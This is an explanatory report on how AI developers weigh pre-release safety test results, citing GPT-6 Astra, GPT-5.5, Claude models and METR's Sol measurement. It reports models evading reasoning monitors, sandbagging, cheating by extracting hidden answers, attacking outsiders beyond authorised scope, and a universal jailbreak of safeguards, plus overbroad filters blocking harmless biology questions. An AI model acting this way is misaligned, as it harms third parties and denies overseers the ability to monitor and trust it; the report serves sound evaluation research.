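By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized that there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

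### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy, because a test of whether people like a model tends to favour one that pleases them too much. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating, so the test was not an independent check on the training.

The experts were better placed to notice the problem, but they had no score to weigh against the good scores. According to Weiss and Bucuvalas's "truth test", evidence that contradicts people's views has to look more rigorous to persuade them. Here, the evidence against launching looked the least rigorous.

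Waiting would have done little harm, because ChatGPT already had a working model, and OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples or run a test designed around their concern. Still, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. People who spend hours with every update probably often find something slightly off, and OpenAI would learn very little from a complaint if testers complained about every update. OpenAI hasn't published how often such complaints turn out to be justified.

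OpenAI considered the warning, which counts as using it under King and Pechman's loose definition, but the warning did not affect the launch. OpenAI changed the release because of how users reacted after the update went out.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Before this episode, OpenAI mostly blocked launches over evaluations of what malicious users could do. It also tested for deception and hallucination, in which a model invents facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop releases. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals or indirect measurements, even when an A/B test looked good.

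OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce such updates in the future and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's framework had no threshold for honesty when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but its promise that deception could stop a launch had been public for more than a year.

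### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI spent several extra weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards, but released the model with another problem unresolved. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's release-day safety overview listed among its main points that this monitoring had become harder.

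To measure the problem, OpenAI gave Astra a task, had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done, and compared the answer with the facts. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Much of the gap disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in a few tests, including one of destructive actions.

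Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems with odd instructions for writing their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI once asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then gave the right answer.

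OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use such abilities to hide sabotage. It told the model to do an ordinary coding job while secretly doing something harmful, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. A monitor designed for the test, which also saw Astra's actions, caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI actually used was less reliable, as Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught by monitors built to detect this.

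OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger seemed mostly limited to tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning. In other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also pointed to the monitoring it had added to the public version, although it considers the model's own good behaviour the main protection and monitoring an extra layer.

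The main objection is that good results are harder to trust when a model has become harder to monitor. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding tasks, a monitor judged Astra's reasoning, so Astra may have received fewer serious flags than Sol partly because it revealed less. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In the same simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research saw such awareness in about half of its samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, both because of this awareness and because it had only three days of testing.

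When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Some of OpenAI's other tests counted actions and did not depend on what the model wrote. In one, after an automatic reviewer blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs and Astra never did. But Astra would have gotten the same score if it had guessed that it was being tested without saying so. OpenAI therefore had fairly good evidence that Astra would behave better than Sol in ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about what Astra would do if it expected not to be caught.

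OpenAI also wrote that it would not let monitoring get worse beyond "a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models were well behaved. The system card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether a later model should be held back.

### What UK AISI found, and when

UK AISI tested Astra for a kind of misbehaviour that had already happened. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that the target uses.

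*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute recreated these conditions. It wrote 100 scenarios in which a model was partway through a hard hacking challenge, had failed so far, and seemed to have internet access by accident. Each scenario named the systems the model was allowed to attack. Other AI models simulated the computers, websites and people, so nothing real was at risk. The institute ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off so it could see everything Astra would try.

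In a typical attack, Astra identified an open-source project that its target used, found the maintainer, and wrote malicious code. It then created a false identity and submitted the code, often with a misleading explanation. In some runs, it first built trust with harmless contributions or used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra tried to deliver the malicious code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, although it faced fewer scenarios. The true rates may be higher, because some runs ended while the model was still struggling to open an account.

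In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra carried one out in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the institute clarified the instructions by adding a sentence that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in these scenarios. The only reply was an automatic instruction to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs.

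OpenAI had a version of this result before it released Astra, but probably not the 29.2% figure. The system card of 3 September reported that Astra had shown the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in an earlier version of the test, and that the institute was still running follow-up experiments. The institute then made the simulations more realistic and published the higher figure on 28 September, 25 days after the release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states that the institute tested the model before its public release, but the institute's reports don't date the more realistic runs.

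OpenAI's safety overview presented Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and did not mention the institute's test. The full system card included the test but gave no result for Sol. Readers on release day could therefore learn that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but not that it did so more often than Sol, its predecessor. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's own honeypot test, which also measured whether a frustrated model would attack something it shouldn't.

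Astra may have attacked because it recognised the institute's simulation and thought nobody would be hurt. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation, and it sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the mistakes it reported did not exist. For example, it dismissed a 64-character file fingerprint as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

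The July incident is a reason not to rely on this explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 had often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects it is being tested.

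OpenAI had a better reason for going ahead. The classifiers the institute switched off are designed to block this kind of activity, and Souly and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have stopped much of it. A developer can reasonably release a model that misbehaves without its safeguards if the safeguards work. The most useful follow-up would have been to run the same scenarios with the classifiers on, but neither OpenAI nor the institute has published such a test.

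The institute published its report on the same day that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model failed to stay within scope. No public evidence connects the two events, and OpenAI continued to sell GPT-6 Astra.

### Results that changed or came late

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer ignored a warning unless they know what the results were at the time. OpenAI changed several of Astra's published figures within hours of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the launch post. The post went up shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, disappeared, and came back later that afternoon.

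| Test | Model | First version | Later version | By the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hard mathematics problems | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Hard mathematics problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Exploiting recent software flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, but under review |

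OpenAI explained that scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of what users could get. The 11.5% for Sol came from a reasoning setting that customers couldn't buy, so OpenAI was considering changing it back. It would not say why it had taken the post down, but told Forlini that the benchmark figures were not the reason.

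Some of the changes favoured Astra, while others helped its rivals. Two Anthropic models, for example, gained between one and two points on a health test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes like these are common because set-ups are still shifting in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what they had changed in a test when they revised a score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not even give the number of questions behind the hallucination figure.

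These changes show that a score quoted from a launch post may not be the one OpenAI's leaders saw. They are not evidence that OpenAI overrode a warning, because most of the figures measured performance rather than danger and the model was already on sale. Changes to the system card are easier to trace because the card includes a change log. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI recorded that it had corrected Astra's health scores after finding a configuration error.

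In other cases, developers released a model before publishing any report on it. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its shorter equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. Google said the first version was experimental, though the public could already use it. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later. By November 2025, both companies were publishing model cards alongside major launches, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1.

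For the weeks that a report was late, nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had passed its tests. The delay doesn't mean that the tests went badly or were never run, since staff may have had less time for writing than for testing.

### Why nobody can count these cases

The GPT-4o case became public because the fault was obvious to ordinary users within days, but the details came out slowly. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, which described the testers' doubts, as much more thorough (Willison, 2025). If the update had been only slightly too flattering, OpenAI would probably not have withdrawn it, and the public might never have heard that anyone had objected.

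The known cases are a biased sample. A developer that overrides a warning has no reason to mention it if nothing goes wrong, and can stay silent if the harm is hard to see or to trace back to the model. The public cases must therefore understate how often developers override warnings. They may also overstate how often doing so ends badly, since visible failures are one of the main reasons cases become public.

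Counting the models released despite warning results would be difficult even with full access to company records, because some warnings are false alarms. Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical developer, runs 40 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%, so Larch would get at least one about 87% of the time. If it cancelled a release after every alarm, it would cancel most releases of harmless models. The count would therefore include many sensible decisions.

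Judging how a developer dealt with each warning would be more useful. Larch's decision is easier to defend if its leaders responded to the particular finding, had said beforehand what result they would accept, and checked after launch whether they had been right. OpenAI checked well after launching the GPT-4o update, monitoring early use and reversing the update within days. With Astra, it responded to the finding about monitoring publicly and in detail, but had not published beforehand what result it would accept. It also gave much less space to UK AISI's result, and its best defence there was a set of classifiers that the institute had switched off.

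## What happens when results are uncertain?

Every test produces some false alarms and misses some dangerous models. Whether a developer should act on a result depends on how often the test is wrong, how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before the test, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Sometimes the right decision is the same whatever the result, even when the test is fairly accurate.

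### The arithmetic of a release decision

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Holding the model back would do 5 units of harm, whether or not it is dangerous. The expected harm from a release is the risk multiplied by 100, which is 2 units here, so Larch should release the model. It should hold the model back if the risk is above 5%.

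Larch then runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 safe models. Only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or about 14%, would be dangerous. Of the 886 models that pass, 4, or about 0.5%, would be dangerous.

| Test result | Risk | Expected harm from release | Best choice if holding back costs 5 | Best choice if holding back costs 20 |
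|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 2% | 2 | Release | Release |
| Model passes | 0.5% | 0.5 | Release | Release |
| Model flagged | 14% | 14 | Hold back | Release |

If Larch would lose 5 by holding back, what it should do depends on the test result. If it would lose 20, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, the threshold for holding back rises to 20% and Larch should release even a flagged model. The test is as accurate as before, but no result would change the decision. The same thing happens if Larch would lose 5 but its leaders count only a quarter of the harm, because most of it would fall on other people.

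The starting estimate of the risk matters too. When holding back costs 5, this test can change Larch's decision only if that estimate is between about 0.7% and 19%. Two executives with different starting estimates can therefore disagree about how to act on the same result, even if both understand it.

Real developers have to guess at most of these numbers. They can't measure what share of dangerous models a test would catch, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous.

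Developers also have options besides releasing a model as it is or holding it back. Suppose Larch can add safeguards that cost 1 unit and prevent 90% of the harm. This is better than an unprotected release whenever the risk is above about 1.1%. At a risk of 2%, Larch should add the safeguards unless the model passes the test. Even if holding back costs 20 and no test result would stop the launch, the test may still determine whether Larch adds safeguards.

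### The "cannot rule out" rule

Some developers treat uncertainty as a reason to add protections. In 2025, Anthropic's rules required it to strengthen its protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating.

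The rule makes most sense when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they prevent. An inconclusive test leaves the estimated risk close to what it was before. For Larch that is 2%, which is high enough to justify safeguards but not cancelling the launch.

Requiring a developer to rule out danger also removes a reason to avoid testing. If it had to add safeguards only when tests proved danger, it could avoid the expense by running weak tests or none. Under this rule, it must add safeguards unless it has tested well enough to rule danger out. But the developer usually still decides what evidence is enough, and it can't require certainty, because no test can show that the risk is zero.

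In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of test. A low score on a "rule-out" test shows that a model is safely below a threshold. A high score on a "rule-in" test, which is harder and usually involves trials with people, shows that the model has crossed it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, and Opus 4 did too well on them to be cleared but not well enough to prove that it was dangerous.

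### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. It used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time on Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at the baseline, ASL-2. The relevant threshold covered helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic concentrated on biology.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

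| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet group | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

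Opus 4's result in the planning trial was narrowly within the limit Anthropic considered acceptable. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been 2.9 times that group's average, which is over the limit. With so few people in each group, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and in the middle zone on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. It did slightly worse on the weapons questions than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

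Sonnet 4 also scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Anthropic's criteria called for more evaluation in that zone, but the company still ruled out ASL-3 for the model. Anthropic cited the planning trial, in which Sonnet 4 had helped only a little more than Sonnet 3.7, and Deloitte's view that the two models were similar. The trial had used an earlier and probably less capable snapshot of Sonnet 4. Anthropic therefore ruled out the threshold by weighing all the evidence, despite one or two ambiguous scores.

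In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said of Opus 4, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." Anthropic reserved the right to remove the stricter safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

### Did the uncertainty cause the safeguards?

The system card attributes the decision to Anthropic's failure to rule out ASL-3 capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces it to the period after the launch of Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on weapons-related tests. The company decided then to protect its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the protections were needed. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected to need practice running them.

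The tests of Opus 4 probably confirmed an existing plan. The earlier results from Sonnet 3.7 are more likely to have changed Anthropic's plans, although Anthropic was also considering how fast its models were improving. The system card does not mention any plan to remove the protections if Opus 4 had scored lower.

Anthropic could act on weak evidence because the safeguards placed a fairly small burden on the company and its users and did not require it to hold the model back. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They used a moderate amount of extra computing power, and approved customers could get exemptions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

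Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that the tests did not give strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in acting. A low score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because written tests don't measure hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment.

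They also found Anthropic's criteria hard to interpret. If the internet group scored 25%, a fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100%. If they couldn't, the Opus 4 group could not have reached the fivefold threshold. The trial might then have reassured Anthropic, but it could not have shown by that measure that the model was dangerous.

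Precaution can also obstruct harmless work when safeguards are broader. In June 2026, Anthropic's much broader biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked many harmless questions. In August, the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A calculation like Larch's can easily leave out the harm to researchers who lose access to a model.

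### When cheating spoiled a measurement

In June 2026, METR produced estimates of the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed by a factor of more than 20. It was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

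| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheat as a failure could understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

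METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. In Larch's terms, the test had barely changed METR's estimate, so the judgement depended mostly on what METR had believed beforehand.

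OpenAI released Sol, which was its best public model when the company slowed work on Astra in August. METR does not report that the failed measurement led to any delay or restriction. Anthropic had treated uncertainty about Opus 4 as a reason for more protection, whereas METR thought it had enough other evidence to rule out that Sol had reached the threshold. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when a test fails, but METR's conclusion could be wrong if ability jumped suddenly, because a long-term trend would not predict the jump.

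METR also drew some reassurance from Sol's bad behaviour. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and shared incidents. METR thought this made OpenAI more likely to catch something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

The argument that open misbehaviour is reassuring and good behaviour is suspicious is plausible, but it makes behavioural tests hard to use in a release decision, because a developer can justify a release after almost any result. METR responded that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults. Ordinary testing before release does not provide that access.

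### Can test scores justify a release by themselves?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, could cause severe harm only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and had basic situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that it had neither.

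*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for weaknesses in the safety case that took about four person-months. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that mattered, that the model lacked the abilities needed for scheming in real use.

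One of their objections was that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and Google DeepMind had not shown that Gemini didn't. If sandbagging meant that Larch's test caught only 20% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a pass would lower the estimated risk from 2% to just 1.8%, and a flag would raise it to only 3.9%, which is below the 5% line. The result would then no longer affect whether to release the model or hold it back, even at the lower cost.

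The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change that nobody had tried to hide. These were accidents, so they don't show that a misaligned model could cause similar harm on purpose, but they weaken the assumption that normal oversight would prevent it.

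Experience in other safety-critical industries suggests that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes release of a system whose inner workings are opaque. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators must also show that their organisations and procedures are sound. An AI developer would similarly need evidence about who uses the model inside the company, what the model can access, and who would notice if it did something wrong.

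This objection sets a demanding standard, and the review did not show that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had published it as exploratory research. If it was only research, the company may have had some of the missing information elsewhere.

The review also shows how hard it is to put real numbers into a calculation like Larch's. The team tried to estimate how much more likely each test result would be if the model lacked an ability than if the model had it. They did not publish figures because the estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two members who did this work found it a useful discipline, but its outputs were not directly useful.

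### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could, in effect, replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated its Mythos models as having reached CB-1, so the open question was whether they had also reached CB-2.

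In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biology safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.1.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Thirty-two participants worked with the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with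 the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

Those figures suggest a large gain in speed, but the work itself was less impressive. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic's verdict makes sense if rare experts are hard to replace because of their good judgement.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agreed with the verdict but doubted that this method would catch a sudden advance before it happened. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and someone may eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. Anthropic had warned of a similar danger in its 2025 system card for Opus 4. It described a "frog-boiling effect" in one biology test, where gradual improvements could hide the fact that a model had crossed a threshold, and declined to treat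 the test as strong evidence that a model was safe.

Anthropic seems to have handled uncertainty differently in the two periods. It acted as though Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold. It admitted it was also unsure about Mythos 5 and 5.1, but acted as though they had not crossed the higher one. A policy change may partly explain this. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on an earlier system card, reports that the version of Anthropic's framework adopted in February 2026 put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so the judgements in June and November may not have used the same one.

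The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2 probably mattered more to specialists than to ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both versions on 9 November. The public got Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research could apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. A finding that the model had reached CB-2 would have created the most pressure to restrict those organisations' access.

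Mowshowitz's most practical complaint was that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. If it had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 5 would cross it, for example, outsiders could have argued about whether 5 was too high before anyone knew the model's score.

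## Does timing decide whether results matter?

Larch, the hypothetical developer, should hold back a flagged model if doing so means a loss of 5 units, but release it if the loss would be 20. That loss usually grows as a launch approaches, so a developer's response to a result can depend on when the result arrives.

### Why the same result costs more later

Three months before a launch, Larch can postpone it by changing a date in an internal plan. By a week before, it has told customers when to expect the model, its partners have built products around it, and its press office has briefed journalists. Postponing then would break promises to customers and partners, which is a legitimate reason to hesitate that Larch didn't have earlier. The money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because Larch can't get it back either way.

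A late result also leaves a developer fewer ways to respond. Larch can adjust a filter in an afternoon, but it can't fit four months of retraining into the last week. It will therefore tend to respond to late findings by adjusting filters, even if its leaders take them as seriously as early ones.

Early tests are less reliable because they examine a snapshot of the model, and later training can add abilities or remove faults, as Anthropic did with the early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research warned about. Suppose a test of Larch's snapshot catches 50% of the models that will be dangerous at release, while a test of the finished model catches 80%. Both wrongly flag 10% of safe models. A flag from the early test raises the risk from 2% to about 9%, and a flag from the late test raises it to 14%. If holding back costs 5 at the early stage, Larch should act on any risk above 5%, so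 the early flag is enough. If the cost has risen to 20 by the last week, the risk must exceed 20%, so even the more accurate late flag doesn't justify holding back. With these numbers, the early test can change Larch's decision as long as it catches more than about a quarter of dangerous models.

Some tests can't be run early. A developer can measure hacking ability on a snapshot of the model, but it may still be adjusting its filters and monitors just before launch. Tests of the finished safeguards therefore tend to come when their results are hardest to act on.

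Having enough time to act on results does not guarantee that anyone will. The few older findings on timeliness mostly linked it to greater use of results, but US cities had years to act on their letter trials and usually didn't.

### Testing times in 2024 and 2025

The original GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is an early example of hurried testing. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Staff had been invited to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A week left little time to investigate a bad result, though the article doesn't prove that OpenAI would have ignored one.

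In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient testing, including automation. This is a reasonable explanation for tests with a fixed set of questions, but automation is less able to replace an expert who needs time to invent a new kind of attack.

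### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. In one of ten attempts, the model completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. To keep the most dangerous help from ordinary users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used a monitor to block high-risk answers, and could suspend suspicious accounts. Security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

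Before the release, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several steps. Experts took six hours to develop it. According to the system card, OpenAI then made "several updates" to the safeguards. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. A later web edition of the card has the same wording and reports no further check.

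OpenAI justified the release by saying that other outside experts had also attacked the safeguards, and that the final configuration blocked every verified, high-severity hacking jailbreak from those experts' campaigns. The company's Safety Advisory Group had also found the safeguards sufficient. But OpenAI did not say that its updates had stopped the jailbreak UK AISI found.

Shakeel Hashim made the critics' case in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer. He argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He thought that testing before release had limited use if the testers couldn't check the result and the company didn't have to listen to them. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he accepted that the new safeguards might work and that monitoring and banning users gave extra protection.

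OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to the finding, but it released the model without learning from the testers who had found the problem whether the changes worked. The faulty version may have been an ordinary mistake unrelated to haste, but OpenAI could still have supplied a working one and let the institute try again. The first attack had taken six hours, so a useful second attempt might have needed only a few days. OpenAI's account doesn't give the dates of the tests or a reason for not waiting. Pressure to launch is a plausible explanation, but the company may also have believed that its other tests had shown that the safeguards worked.

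### How long outside testers get

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared developers' practices with the code, partly by surveying the companies. It reported the longest continuous period of access that some developers had given any outside evaluator before release, but gave no period for Anthropic. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the Anthropic figure below.

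| Developer and model | Access before release | Version tested | Did outside tests finish before wide internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Early snapshot | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Longest: more than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Early snapshots and final launch candidates | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Longest: more than 3 weeks, up to 5 | A preview version | Not stated |
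| xAI, Grok 4 | Longest: more than 5 weeks | Final round used the released version | Yes |

Most of these figures are maximums, so other evaluators may have had much less time. Only xAI clearly gave evaluators more than 20 business days, and it did not name them. Charnock and colleagues, who relied on public information, found no developer that appeared to have given more than 20. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of independent outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

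Some testing periods in 2026 were even shorter. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI had spent only a few days attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards when that model went on sale. These individual cases don't show whether testing periods are getting shorter in general.

The last column matters for risks inside a company, because results that arrive before the public launch may still be late if thousands of employees are already using the model.

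### A proposal for describing access

Developers can claim to offer "pre-release access" while giving testers very different things. Charnock and colleagues propose describing access by what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

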